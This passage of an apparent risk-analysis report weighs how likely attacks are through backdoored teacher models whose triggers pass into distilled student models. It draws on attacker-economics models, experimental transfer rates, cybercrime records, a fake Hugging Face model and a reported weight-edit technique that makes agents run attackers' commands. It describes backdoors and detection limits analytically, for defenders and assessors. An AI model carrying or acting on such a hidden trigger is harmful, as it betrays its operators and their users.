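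If attackers' costs are spread evenly between 20 and 100, the attack probability is 50% at an ease of 0.6 and 12.5% at 0.3, so halving the ease cuts successful attacks to an eighth. But if the payoff were 500 and costs were again spread between 0 and 100, every attacker would still find the deployment worth attacking at an ease of 0.3. The number of attacks wouldn't change, and successes would fall only by half. Protection therefore deters attacks least for the most valuable deployments.

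The deterrent effect also disappears if attackers don't know about the protection, although a secret filter can still stop attacks. The calculation covers only one deployment, so it doesn't account for where deterred attackers go instead.

### Attackers who choose imperfectly

An attacker who knew the exact ease, payoff and cost would always attack when the expected profit was positive and never when it was negative. Real attackers make mistakes, have moods and hear about targets by chance, so their attack probability should rise gradually with the prospect. Economists often describe this with a logistic curve:

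$$a = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s \times g - c)/\tau}}$$

Here $g$ and $c$ are the payoff and cost from the supplier's calculation, and $\tau$ measures how erratic the attacker is. The curve is almost a step when $\tau$ is very small, and the probability of an attack is close to one half when $\tau$ is very large.

The table assumes a payoff of 100 and a cost of 25, so an attack breaks even at an ease of 0.25. Each cell gives the attack probability, followed by the probability of a successful attack.

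| Ease | Perfect chooser | Slightly erratic (τ = 10) | Very erratic (τ = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100% / 60% | 97% / 58% | 67% / 40% |
| 0.30 | 100% / 30% | 62% / 19% | 53% / 16% |
| 0.15 | 0% / 0% | 27% / 4.0% | 45% / 6.8% |

The first halving, from 0.6 to 0.3, does not deter attackers who choose perfectly, but the second, to 0.15, deters all of them. The second halving cuts successes by a factor of 4.6 when attackers are slightly erratic and by 2.3 when they are very erratic. In this model, protection always prevents at least its direct share of successes, but how much more it prevents depends on where the deployment starts and how carefully attackers choose.

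Nobody has measured a response curve for suppliers of backdoored teachers. The shape is plausible, but any particular value of $\tau$ is a guess.

### Should the threat be a fixed number?

Analysts of terrorism have argued for years over a formula that multiplies the same quantities:

$$\text{Risk} = \text{Threat} \times \text{Vulnerability} \times \text{Consequence}$$

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs, and consequence is the resulting loss. The first two correspond to $a$ and $s$. Multiplying $a$ by $s$ is correct for a single deployment at one moment. The argument is about cases where analysts compare or combine many targets, or change the defences.

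Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticises methods that US agencies were using to decide which infrastructure to protect. He objects that the formula doesn't adjust for correlations among its three terms, that analysts can't simply add up the resulting risks, and that the scores don't show how best to divide a budget. He also considers the numbers subjective and ambiguous.

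The objection about correlation is the covariance problem again, and ignoring the covariance between attack probability and ease can rank targets in the wrong order. For example, another 100 deployments might all have an attack probability of 0.1 and an ease of 0.15. Multiplying averages gives 0.71 expected successes for the 100 deployments above and 1.5 for this second group, so the second group looks about twice as risky. But the correct expected number for the first group is 3.09, about twice that of the second.

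Cox's deeper objection is to estimating an intelligent opponent's actions without modelling how it pursues its goals. Suppose analysts estimate a 50% chance that a coding agent will be attacked and a 10% chance that an attack would succeed, and a new safeguard then lowers the second figure to 4%. If they leave the first at 50%, they will predict that the chance of a successful attack falls from 5% to 2%, which ignores any attackers the safeguard deters.

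Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, add that an estimate can change the behaviour it is meant to predict. If attackers read a defender's ranking of likely attacks and avoid the top ones, expecting the defender to be prepared for them, the ranking will be wrong. If they are unsure what will work and try whatever the defender ranks as easiest, even a random ranking will prove correct. This matters for backdoors mainly when assessors publish their findings about particular deployments.

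They also show that the probabilities depend on what the attacker can learn before acting. In their example, an attacker can carry out only one of two plans, plan A with a 30% chance of success or plan B with a 60% chance, and picks whichever looks more likely to work. The success figures in the table follow from their numbers.

| What the attacker can find out first | Tries A | Tries B | Tries neither | Chance of a successful attack | Success per attack |
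|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0% | 100% | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Whether B would work | 40% | 60% | 0% | 72% | 72% |
| Whether each would work | 30% | 42% | 28% | 72% | 100% |

A defender who doesn't know which row applies can't give a single correct threat for plan A, because 0%, 30% and 40% are all consistent with the same starting facts. Brown and Cox say the risk to the defender is lowest in the last row, where the attacker sometimes gives up, but in their own figures only the number of attacks is lower. The chance of a successful attack is 72%, compared with 60% when the attacker knows nothing.

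The last row roughly describes a supplier who could find out whether a student had inherited a backdoor before trying to profit from it. This supplier would attack less often than one who had to guess, and would nearly always succeed.

Patience has a similar effect. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who waits until the chance of success reaches some minimum. Suppose that chance varies evenly between 0 and 1 from day to day, as the deployment's operator changes tools and filters. An attacker who waits for at least 0.5 will succeed 75% of the time on average, and one who waits for at least 0.9 will succeed 95% of the time but find a suitable day only one day in ten. The deployment is the same in both cases, so the success rate per attack depends partly on the attacker's patience.

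### Working out the threat from the attacker's side

Adversarial risk analysis calculates the probability of an attack by working through the attacker's decision. The analyst considers what the attacker would gain and lose from each option. Since she doesn't know the attacker's real preferences and beliefs, she tries many plausible sets of them, finds the attacker's best choice for each, and counts how often that choice is to attack. *Insider threat modeling* (2019), one of many applications of the method, credits it to 2009 work by Insua and colleagues, who wanted to fix weaknesses in both conventional risk analysis and game theory.

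For the coding agent, suppose the assessor thinks that a successful attack could be worth 10,000, 40,000 or 100,000 to a supplier and that an attempt could cost 2,000 or 5,000, with all six combinations equally likely. At an ease of 10%, the attack is profitable in three of the six, so the attack probability is 50%. If the new safeguard reduces the ease to 4%, the attack is profitable only with the highest payoff and the lower cost, so the attack probability falls to 17%. The chance of a successful attack then falls from 5% to 0.67%. She would have predicted 2%, three times as much, if she had assumed that the attack probability would stay at 50%.

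This calculation assumes that every attacker chooses perfectly. The response it produces is gradual only because the assessor doesn't know the attackers' payoffs and costs.

*An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to a document-management company with 60 employees and 90 computers. A competitor may flood the company's website with traffic to take away its customers. The competitor can see which protection the company has bought and makes 0 to 30 attempts, weighing the market share it could win against the cost of attacking and a chance of detection that experts put at 0.2%. The researchers simulate this decision to estimate the attack probability for each set of defences.

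For ordinary computer viruses, they instead use a fixed monthly infection rate for each set of defences. This is good enough because most viruses spread everywhere, so infections look random to the company. An assessor can make the same division for AI systems, using plain frequencies for untargeted threats and a model of the attacker for targeted ones.

The method still needs judgements about what attackers want. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, say that the opponent's probable action is the hardest quantity to obtain in practice and that every way of estimating it takes significant effort. The analyst may not even know whether the opponent calculates its best move, follows a simple habit or chooses partly at random.

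The advantage is that she has to state her assumptions about payoff and cost, so others can check them, at least when the attacker wants money.

### The case for the simpler formula

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defend the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence as a useful first indicator of risk. They accept that terrorists adapt, so they propose estimating the probabilities for current defences and again when those defences change. They would show decision-makers both estimates, because a defender often can't tell whether attackers have noticed a change.

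They also argue that a number, even an uncertain one, is clearer than words. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped write it, had meant a 65% chance, but readers at the State Department had understood something much lower. When Kent asked his co-authors what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Members of a security team who agree that a backdoor attack is "likely" could disagree just as widely about its probability.

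Brown and Cox reply in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't base an estimate on knowledge that only the attacker has. This is true, but it is also a problem for adversarial risk analysis, whose results depend on the ranges the analyst chooses.

Ezell and colleagues agree with the other side that analysts should revise the threat estimate when defences change. Much of the remaining dispute is over whether experts can do that well without a model of the attacker. The simple formula is probably adequate for an operator with one deployment and no plans to change it. It is a poor way to compare safeguards unless analysts re-estimate the threat for each one, and it fails when applied to averages over deployments that differ widely.

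*CyGATE* (Jiang, Oo and colleagues, 2025) combines both approaches. It simulates a defender who decides which software flaws to repair first by multiplying the value of the system, the share of that value at risk and the predicted likelihood of exploitation. The simulated attacker observes some of the defender's moves and changes its plans, so the defender uses the product to set priorities within a game rather than as a forecast of the attacker on its own.

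### When attackers prefer hard targets

Attackers choose deployments by expected profit, $s \times g - c$, where $s$ is the probability of success, $g$ is the payoff and $c$ is the cost. They therefore favour easy deployments only when payoffs and costs are similar across deployments. If valuable deployments have better protection, attackers may aim most of their attempts at hard targets, which makes the covariance between attack probability and ease negative.

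Suppose 10 of 100 deployments belong to banks, with an ease of 0.05 and an attack probability of 0.5 because the payoff is huge. The other 90 are hobby chatbots, with an ease of 0.6 and an attack probability of 0.02. There are again 6.8 expected attacks, but only 1.33 of them are expected to succeed, or about 20%. The average ease is 0.545, so multiplying it by the expected number of attacks would predict 3.7 successes, 2.8 times the correct figure.

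Attackers choose just as carefully here as in the first example, but the relation between payoff and protection is different. No published data show which pattern is more common among students of open-weight teachers, so an assessor can't assume that selection always makes attacks more successful than average. The harm can also be large even when the success rate per attack is low. Attacks on the banks account for only 0.25 of the 1.33 expected successes, but they could do more harm than all the others combined.

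Attackers who don't choose their targets bring the covariance between attack probability and ease close to zero. If an attacker sends the same triggered message to every public chatbot, each has the same attack probability, so the average ease of public chatbots is a good estimate of the success rate. The covariance over public and private deployments together would still be positive, because the attacker can't reach private deployments, which makes both their attack probability and their ease low.

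When ordinary users set off the backdoor, the attacker also doesn't choose among deployments after release. If an assessor counts a deployment as attacked only when it has inherited the backdoor, the attacked deployments will by definition be easier to attack than average, but that difference comes from inheritance of the backdoor rather than the attacker's judgement.

Differences between attackers can also make a record of attacks misleading. Brown and Cox give an invented record in which attacks of type A succeeded four times as often as attacks of type B, even though B was easier for every attacker.

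| Attackers | Type A: successes / attempts | Type B: successes / attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 500 / 1,000 (50%) | 10 / 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 / 100 (5%) | 100 / 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 / 1,100 (46%) | 110 / 1,011 (11%) |

The total for A looks high because skilled attackers made most of the attempts. In the same way, a model family could get a reputation for being weak because the best-equipped suppliers happened to target it. To compare two families fairly, an assessor would need to know who attacked each one, but victims often never find out.

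### One poisoned teacher, many victims at once

The covariance equation gives the expected number of successes but not how they are spread over time. Students of one teacher can share the same backdoor, so attacks on them tend to succeed or fail together.

*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) gives a formula for the probability $L$ that at least one of $N$ attacks gets through $n$ defences, each of which fails with probability $p$:

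$$L = 1 - (1 - p^n)^N$$

If two defences each fail 20% of the time, a single attack has a 4% chance of getting through both, and the chance that at least one of 50 independent attacks does is 87%. If all 50 attacks used the same backdoor and faced the same two filters, so that either every attack got through or none did, the chance would stay at 4%. For real students of one teacher, it should lie between 4% and 87%.

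A shared backdoor makes it less likely that any attack succeeds in a given year, but much more likely that many deployments are compromised at once. Suppose 100 deployments average three successful attacks a year between them. That average could come from each deployment having an independent 3% chance of being compromised each year. It could also come from a 5% chance each year that a supplier compromises 60 of them through a shared teacher, if no attacks succeed otherwise.

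| | Independent attacks | Shared teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Expected successes per year | 3 | 3 |
| Chance of at least one success in a year | 95% | 5% |
| Chance of ten or more successes in a year | 0.09% | 5% |
| Standard deviation of yearly successes | 1.7 | 13 |

The companies that share a teacher have a 60% chance of going ten years without an incident, although their average risk is the same as the other group's.

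Adding more deployments doesn't smooth out a shared risk. If every deployment has the same probability $m$ of suffering a successful attack, and the correlation between any two of them is $\rho$, the variance of the share $X$ of deployments that suffer one is

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = \frac{m(1-m)}{N}\,\big[1 + (N-1)\rho\big]$$

When $\rho$ is zero, this shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows. Otherwise it never falls below $\rho \times m(1-m)$, however many deployments there are. An insurer who covers a thousand students of one teacher is therefore much more exposed than one who covers students of a thousand teachers.

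Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, reach a similar result for financial institutions whose AI agents share a foundation model. They also distinguish attacks from accidents such as faulty updates, because an attacker chooses when to strike and which model to target. A model that many institutions share becomes an attractive target. The paper is preliminary and mathematical, and its numbers are illustrative rather than estimated from real systems.

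In their model, the damage from the shared risk rises with the number of agents if the attacker's prize grows with that number but the attacker's cost doesn't. Only backdoors that need no separate work for each deployment would meet this condition.

Clustering also reduces how much an assessor can learn from past attacks. Sixty successes through one teacher show that one backdoor worked in 60 places, but they are weak evidence about the next teacher. An assessor who treated them as 60 independent observations would be far too confident in any success rate calculated from them.

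### How to read averages from experiments

Researchers usually choose teachers and students because they are available, affordable or typical of current practice. Averaging results over these teacher-student pairs gives each pair equal weight, while an average over real attacks would give more weight to the pairs that attackers chose. The two averages agree only if attackers choose pairs at random or if their choices happen to be unrelated to how easy each pair is to attack.

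A backdoor's average success rate can depend heavily on which students attackers target. The less transferable version of the backdoor tested by Sumit and colleagues had success rates of 79% in Gemma students, 47% in Llama students and 16% in Qwen students, an unweighted average of 47%. If 80% of attacks were on Gemma students, 15% on Llama students and 5% on Qwen students, the average success rate would be 71%. If the valuable deployments all used Qwen, and attackers therefore made 80% of their attacks on Qwen students and 5% on Gemma students, it would be 24%.

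In all nine teacher-student pairings in the experiment, one version of the backdoor became less selective after distillation, meaning that students distinguished the real trigger from other inputs less well than their teachers did. The other version became more selective in the Qwen and Llama students and changed little in Gemma. Averaging the two versions would describe a supplier who chose between them at random, with equal odds. A supplier who had tested both would use the one that transferred well, but might use either without testing them.

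The six older backdoors that De Muri and colleagues tested first hardly worked in students. Their average success rate is a fair guide to suppliers who reuse an old method without checking it, but not to those who design backdoors to survive distillation. De Muri and colleagues leave open how well their own backdoor would work if the supplier knew less about the student's data or could alter only a small part of the teacher's data.

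In experiments by Fu and colleagues, students trained by on-policy distillation reliably inherited backdoors even when very few training prompts contained the trigger. But every teacher already had an attack success rate of at least 85% and a false trigger rate of at most 10%. The result therefore applies to suppliers who have built a strong backdoor and to developers who use this form of distillation. Training experiments cannot show how many such suppliers or developers there are.

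Papers would be more useful to assessors if they always reported each pair separately. An assessor could then weight the pairs to fit the attackers she worries about, or give the range if she didn't know which weights to use. For the three model families above, that range is 16% to 79%.

### What a worst case can and can't predict

A worst-case result is sometimes a better guide than an average. Khodabakhsh and Akhtar (2021) point out in *Unknown Presentation Attack Detection Against Rational Attackers* that most earlier work on detecting faked faces assumes attackers choose a method at random. Suppose a detector catches nine kinds of fake 99% of the time and a tenth kind 40% of the time. Its average detection rate is 93%, but an attacker who knows about the weakness and can afford the tenth kind will be caught only 40% of the time.

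They conclude that a defender should try to raise the lowest detection rate rather than the average. This assumes that attackers can learn the rates through trial and error and from each other's experience, and for simplicity it ignores differences in the resources each attack requires. People who fake faces may be able to learn the rates this way, but a supplier whose teacher model has only a few students mostly can't.

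Khodabakhsh and Akhtar also describe a compromise that sorts attackers into groups by budget or skill, finds the worst attack available to each group, and weights the results by how common each group is. A defender of student models could use careless uploaders, skilled criminals and insiders as the groups. The weights would still be guesses, but a reader could see how much the answer depends on them.

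A worst case doesn't predict how often attacks happen, even if it predicts how often they succeed. The 78.9% success rate that De Muri and colleagues measured in one badly damaged student shows what is possible in the laboratory. It is not evidence of how many suppliers exist, how many developers use their teachers, or whether an attack would be worthwhile for the supplier.

An attack that is devastating in a demonstration can be very rare in practice if it costs more on average than it brings in. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* gives the example of guessing dogs' names as passwords. Banks and colleagues similarly criticize game theory because it often assumes that the opponent will do the most damaging thing possible, and so recommends expensive protection against opponents who may be less ruthless or less calculating.

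A worst case is most useful for a deployment where even one successful attack would be intolerable, because its operator can't safely rely on attackers staying away. For other deployments, the attack probability can matter more than the ease. A student with an ease of 90% and a yearly attack probability of one in 10,000 would suffer a successful attack about once in 11,000 years. A student with an ease of 10% and a yearly attack probability of one in ten would suffer a successful attack about once a century.

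## What recorded attacks show about attackers' choices

There is no public record of attacks by suppliers of backdoored teachers, so evidence about how they might choose targets has to come from other attackers. Security companies log the attacks their products detect, which provides a great deal of evidence about criminals who break into ordinary computers. These criminals face a similar decision, since they pay to develop or buy a method and then decide where to use it.

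### Old exploits stay in use for years

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, which is a flaw in a program. Common security standards advise organisations to repair every severe vulnerability, on the theory that an attacker who can exploit one will eventually do so. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, argue that most attackers are "work-averse" and won't develop a new exploit while an old one still brings in enough.

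Their model is about mass attackers, who want to compromise as many computers as possible and don't mind whose they are. Developing a reliable exploit is expensive, but keeping it in use costs very little. It gradually loses value as people repair their computers, until a new exploit becomes worth its cost. If the attacker adds a new exploit at time $T$, the expected income at a later time $t$ is

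$$rN\left(\theta_V\, e^{-\lambda t} + (\theta_{V\cup v} - \theta_V)\, e^{-\lambda (t-T)}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of computers, $r$ is the average income from a vulnerable one, and $\lambda$ is the rate at which people repair them. The old exploits work on a share $\theta_V$ of all computers, and the old and new exploits together work on a share $\theta_{V\cup v}$. The first term is the remaining income from the old exploits, and the second is the income from computers that only the new exploit works on.

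Suppose an old exploit works on 400,000 computers, and each one is worth 0.10 to the attacker. Once people have patched 90% of them, which can take more than six months, 40,000 are left. A new exploit would cost 5,000 to develop. If it works on a different version of the program and reaches another 100,000 computers, it brings in 10,000 and is worth the cost. If it uses another flaw in the same version, then in the model it reaches no additional computers, so the attacker has no reason to pay for it.

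The model predicts that mass attackers will mostly use one exploit for each version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new ones.

To test this, the researchers used records from more than a million computers running products of the security company Symantec. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, an earlier version of the work by Allodi and Massacci, gives the period as July 2009 to July 2012. The "two million attack signatures" in the later paper's subtitle are about 2.3 million records, each describing two successive attacks on similar computers and the time between them. There were only 1,573 distinct signatures, the patterns Symantec's products use to recognise attacks.

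The evidence is clearest that attackers are slow to adopt new exploits. For about 800 days after an attack, the next one was more likely to use the same vulnerability than a new one. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit.

The prediction that attackers would use only one exploit per software version had less support. It held for browser plug-ins, but the results for server software were inconclusive. In Internet Explorer, attackers switched to another flaw in the same version more often than the model predicts. Allodi and colleagues traced this to a single pair of flaws whose exploit code was almost identical, so the second exploit took almost no extra work. Without that pair, the data matched the prediction. This explanation fits the theory well, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result.

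Their test of whether attackers prefer easy flaws is indirect. When the second attack in a pair used an easy flaw, the pair affected 27% to 37% fewer computers. They count this as support because an exploit that costs less needs fewer victims to be profitable. But the same result could mean that attackers used easy flaws less.

The effects are also small. Each additional year between two attacks was associated with 7% to 9% fewer affected computers. The model's own variables explained less than 2% of the variation in how many computers a pair of attacks affected. Adding the victim's country, type and usual number of attacks raised that to about 13%. Cost seems to influence what attackers do in general, but an assessor couldn't use these results to predict which attack a particular company will face.

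The reason may not be laziness but that very few people can write a working exploit, or that attackers have trouble finding sellers for the parts they need. Allodi and colleagues doubt that skilled developers are so scarce, because competing sellers offer exploits in underground markets, but they can't rule out a shortage with these data.

A supplier with a working backdoored teacher would have the same reason to keep using it. But a developer may replace a student with a newer model after a few months, and the backdoor would be lost unless the new model had also learned from that teacher. The supplier might then have to pay for new teachers much more often than these criminals paid for new exploits, which would make the business less attractive.

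### A tenth of vulnerabilities, nine tenths of attacks

Mass attackers also ignore most of the flaws they could exploit. Allodi (2018), in *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk*, reports his earlier finding that 10% of vulnerabilities accounted for 90% of attacks on a million internet users. The average vulnerability in that tenth was therefore attacked 81 times as often as the average one outside it.

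Two estimates suggest that attackers exploit only a small share of vulnerabilities, though the size of that share depends on how researchers count. Allodi cites an estimate of about 15% of disclosed vulnerabilities, while the paper on work-averse attackers gives a figure of 100 out of 50,000, or 0.2%, for web attacks.

Price may explain part of the concentration. Allodi infiltrated a Russian criminal market and found 38 packages of exploits priced from $100 to $8,000. If one exploit was twice the price of another, the odds that Symantec had seen criminals use it on a large scale were half as high, so a 50% chance would become 33%. The odds were twice as high for exploits whose advertisements had twice as many replies. These are correlations, and cheap exploits also tended to be older, so their age may have contributed to their wide use.

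A low price does seem to attract attackers, as the supplier's calculation would suggest. But the concentration in Allodi's figures is among attack methods, not victims. A criminal can carefully choose which exploit to rent, then try it on every computer that visits a hacked website, with hardly any choice of victim. The selection effect described earlier depends on attackers preferring some deployments to others, and these figures can't show whether they do.

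A backdoored teacher is probably the closest equivalent to a vulnerability here. If suppliers behaved like exploit sellers, a few teachers would account for most attacks, and successful attacks would come in clusters. This would apply mainly to backdoors that a supplier can exploit automatically in many deployments. Allodi limits his conclusions to untargeted attacks, and suggests that probabilities may not be meaningful when a well-equipped attacker adapts its methods to one victim. His results are therefore better evidence about attacks on many hobby chatbots than about an attack on a bank's internal model.

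### Why criminals left industrial controllers alone

A weakness that anyone can exploit may still attract very few attackers. Industrial control systems run factory machines, power equipment and the heating in large buildings. Many are directly accessible from the internet and execute any correctly formatted command without requiring a password. Security researchers had warned for nearly a decade that criminals would exploit this on a large scale. In their 2020 study *When will my PLC support Mirai?*, Dodson, Beresford and Thomas set out to explain why that hadn't happened.

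They first confirmed that the devices were still exposed. About 100,000 were visible online, up from about 8,000 in 2011. They tracked roughly 10,000 of these for up to four years. Over 60% kept the same internet address for years, and fewer than a quarter ever received a software update, so an attacker would have had almost unlimited time to prepare.

The researchers then looked for attackers in three places.

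| Where they looked | What they examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys | A year of activity on 120 imitation industrial devices in 22 countries | About 1,000 attempts to change how equipment behaved, of which nine used an industrial protocol |
| Hijacked devices | About 150,000 internet addresses a day infected with Mirai, malware that takes over routers and webcams | Fewer than 1% also hosted an industrial device, and none of the infected machines was searching for such devices |
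| Criminal forums | More than 70 million posts from over ten years | Fewer than 30 relevant discussions |

Nearly all of the 1,000 attempts on the decoys came from versions of Mirai trying to log in to an imitation router. The nine industrial attacks amount to about one per decoy every 13 years. Dodson and colleagues warn against reading much into that rate, because someone attacking a particular factory has no reason to visit a decoy. The researchers also left out forum posts in Russian and other languages, and skilled attackers may not discuss their plans on public forums. Still, three quite different sources all point to very little interest in attacking industrial devices.

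The researchers explain this mostly by the effort and expense of an attack and its likely return. The devices come from dozens of manufacturers, each with its own hardware and software, and the largest group from one manufacturer had fewer than 10,000 devices. Criminals could instead target 2.5 billion Android devices. Testing an attack could also require equipment worth thousands of dollars and months of work by someone who knew the field.

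The rewards were also poor. Most controllers have too little computing power to mine cryptocurrency, and they hold no personal or financial records worth a ransom. A factory could replace a locked controller as it would a broken one. Attackers also couldn't easily predict how a change would affect the machinery, and a visible fault would expose the malware. The authorities had prosecuted several people for attacks on industrial systems but rarely pursued minor cybercriminals.

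This resembles the earlier example of the hobby chatbot, which was easy to attack but not worth attacking. It also shows that experts can be wrong for years if they predict attacks from weaknesses alone. But the study is about large-scale crime, and states have attacked industrial systems, as with Stuxnet, so it offers little reassurance to an operator with a powerful enemy.

Students of a backdoored teacher differ from one another in some of the same ways industrial controllers do, so an attacker usually has to do separate work to exploit each one. Their shared backdoor makes them more alike than the controllers, but it gives the attacker only initial access.

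Dodson and colleagues expected the industrial devices to become more attractive to attackers as manufacturers adopted common operating systems and more powerful hardware. AI agents could become more attractive for a similar reason. If many companies ran their student models in the same agent software with similar permissions, a supplier could use one procedure on all of them, and each attack would take less work.

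### SolarWinds: over 16,000 affected, about a hundred exploited

The clearest evidence about how attackers choose victims comes from an espionage case. Intruders added malicious code to updates for Orion, network management software from the Texas company SolarWinds, and customers who installed those updates also installed the code. The intruders could then choose which of these customers to pursue, much as a supplier could choose among student models that have inherited its backdoor.

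In an initial account on 5 January 2021, US agencies said the attack had affected about 18,000 public and private customers, but they believed "a much smaller number" had suffered further intrusion (CISA, *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)*, 2021). They described the intruders as likely Russian and their purpose as gathering intelligence.

In March, Ugoretz (2021) gave a US Senate committee more exact figures on behalf of the FBI in *Statement of Tonya Ugoretz*. The attack had affected more than 16,000 customers, and investigators had so far found that the intruders had gone further with nine federal agencies and fewer than 100 other organisations. At most 108 customers, or less than 0.7% of those affected, were therefore known to have been attacked further.

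Fortune (2021) concluded that the hackers had left most recipients of the malicious update alone. This is the most natural reading, because a spy agency wants information from particular organisations, has limited staff to collect it, and increases its risk of discovery with every intrusion. When the investigation began, only about one in 150 affected customers was known to have lost data.

These figures measure how selective the intruders were, but not how often they succeeded, because they count known victims and leave out failed attempts. The investigation was still under way in March 2021, so the final count could be higher. The figures also don't show how many of the other customers the intruders could have exploited.

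NotPetya also spread through a software update, but its pattern was very different. According to Ugoretz, Russian government hackers put malicious code into an update for Ukrainian accounting software and crippled shipping companies, pharmaceutical manufacturers and hospitals around the world. The malware encrypted computers, leaving no way to recover them. Dodson and colleagues put the number of direct victims in the tens of thousands.

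NotPetya spread by itself, so its makers didn't need to pick victims one at a time, and destroying data can't be kept secret for long. They seem to have made their main choice before release, by selecting software popular in Ukraine. A supplier whose backdoor works without further attention would be in a similar position. A supplier that has to work separately and secretly on each deployment would have more reason to behave like the SolarWinds intruders.

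Two cases are too few to show how common each pattern is, and states were responsible for both. A criminal might pursue more of the affected customers than a spy would, because almost any company has something a criminal could sell or hold for ransom.

### The fake Privacy Filter

Attackers are already active on the sites where developers download models. In late April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes an imitation that the AI security company HiddenLayer discovered on Hugging Face on 7 May.

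The fake repository used the model's name and copied its description almost word for word. The main difference was an instruction to run a file included in the download. On Windows, running the file installed a program that stole saved passwords, login sessions, cryptocurrency wallets and other private files. On other systems the attack failed. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

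By then it was first on the site's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly" inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns and looked automatically generated. The number of real victims is unknown and could be a small fraction of the downloads.

The same investigation found six other repositories with a nearly identical malicious file, all uploaded by one account on 24 April. Most had the names of well-known models. One was presented as a Qwen model distilled from Anthropic's Claude, so the uploader apparently thought people looking for distilled models were worth reaching.

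An unknown uploader may therefore be able to attract users by using a famous company's name and faking the signs of popularity. Nobody trains a student model from a fake download, but fake downloads can push a model up a list where real developers will see it.

The attackers used this opportunity to spread ordinary data-stealing code, although they could have spread a model with a hidden backdoor. The makers of some earlier malicious models on the site also chose ordinary malicious code. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports that those models misused a common file format to open a connection that let an outsider control the victim's computer.

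An example with invented numbers shows why an attacker might prefer ordinary malware to a backdoored teacher. Suppose 1,000 people download a malicious model, 300 of them run the file on a suitable computer, and each victim is worth 50 to the thief. The thief earns 15,000 almost immediately. Now suppose the download is a backdoored teacher. Perhaps 50 people use it to train a student, 10 students inherit the backdoor, and the supplier finds and reaches one of them. To earn as much, the supplier would need that one deployment to be worth 15,000, as much as 300 ordinary victims, and might have to wait months for the money.

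The easier method is probably the better one for most thieves, as the work-averse model predicts. They have little reason to develop a new method while an old one still works on people who run unfamiliar files. But the record from model hubs is biased towards malicious code, because security companies know how to recognise it, while a backdoor in the weights can pass their scans.

Attackers can also combine the two methods. HiddenLayer warned victims to replace their cloud credentials and the keys they use to log in to other machines. A thief with the right credentials could alter models a company has already built and trusts, without persuading anyone to adopt a new one.

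### Has anyone used a backdoor in model weights?

By late 2026, there appeared to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker using a backdoor in a language model's weights against a real victim. Microsoft made the most recent statement, reported in November in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). Its researchers altered a very small part of a model so that an agent would run an attacker's command when it encountered a trigger, but the company had not seen attackers use the technique.

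That statement covers only one method, which Microsoft had just made public, and attackers may have used others. But it agrees with Semgrep's earlier report of no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model.

AISLE, the security company behind the Linux kernel demonstration, takes the opposite view and writes that this kind of attack "has already happened in the wild". Its example, PoisonGPT, was a demonstration in which a model that inserted lies into its answers appeared on a public hub looking just like the original. This shows that such a model can get onto a hub, but not that anyone has used one to cause harm.

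There are three plausible explanations for the lack of confirmed cases, and they have different implications for somebody assessing a deployment.

Such attacks may be rare. Cost can't fully explain this, since Paxton-Fear made a backdoor for less than $100, but a lack of worthwhile targets could. Until recently most language models could only write text. Agents now often run unattended with privileged access to a company's systems, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, which cites Microsoft's announcement. If attackers have only recently had much to gain, the absence of attacks in earlier years is a poor guide to the next few.

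Alternatively, attacks may have happened without anyone noticing. Microsoft calls detection inherently challenging. Its researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos told Help Net Security that advanced AI agents can spot suspicious changes in a model's weights, but that reliable detection requires comparing them with the original weights. Kevin Kirkwood, Exabeam's security chief, pointed out to ITPro that Microsoft had given no detection or false-alarm rates for this approach, and said the "sleeper agent" framing "gets ahead of the evidence".

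How much the lack of confirmed cases proves depends on the chance of finding each one. If $n$ backdoored models are in circulation and investigators have an independent chance $d$ of finding each, the probability that they find none is

$$(1-d)^n$$

The table gives the largest number of backdoored models for which there would still be at least a 5% chance of finding none.

| Chance of finding each one | Backdoored models that could exist |
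|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |

Nobody knows the real value of $d$, but it must differ between kinds of attack. An agent that runs a thief's commands may cause an incident that somebody investigates, although the investigators might blame the data theft on a stolen password and never examine the model. A model that slightly favours one company's products might never cause an incident. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore better evidence against noisy attacks than against quiet ones.

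Inherited backdoors could be the hardest to find. Microsoft's method relies on a direct edit making large changes to a few of a model's weights, while ordinary training changes the weights broadly. A student learns its teacher's backdoor through ordinary training, so its weights may not show those concentrated changes. No one seems to have tested the method on students.

The third explanation is that attackers have easier ways to get what they want. It has the most direct support, since criminals on model hubs have repeatedly used ordinary malware when they could have tried a backdoor. It would keep backdoors rare only while the easier methods work. Better protection against malware could then lead to more backdoors, which wouldn't happen if the cause were a lack of interest in AI systems.

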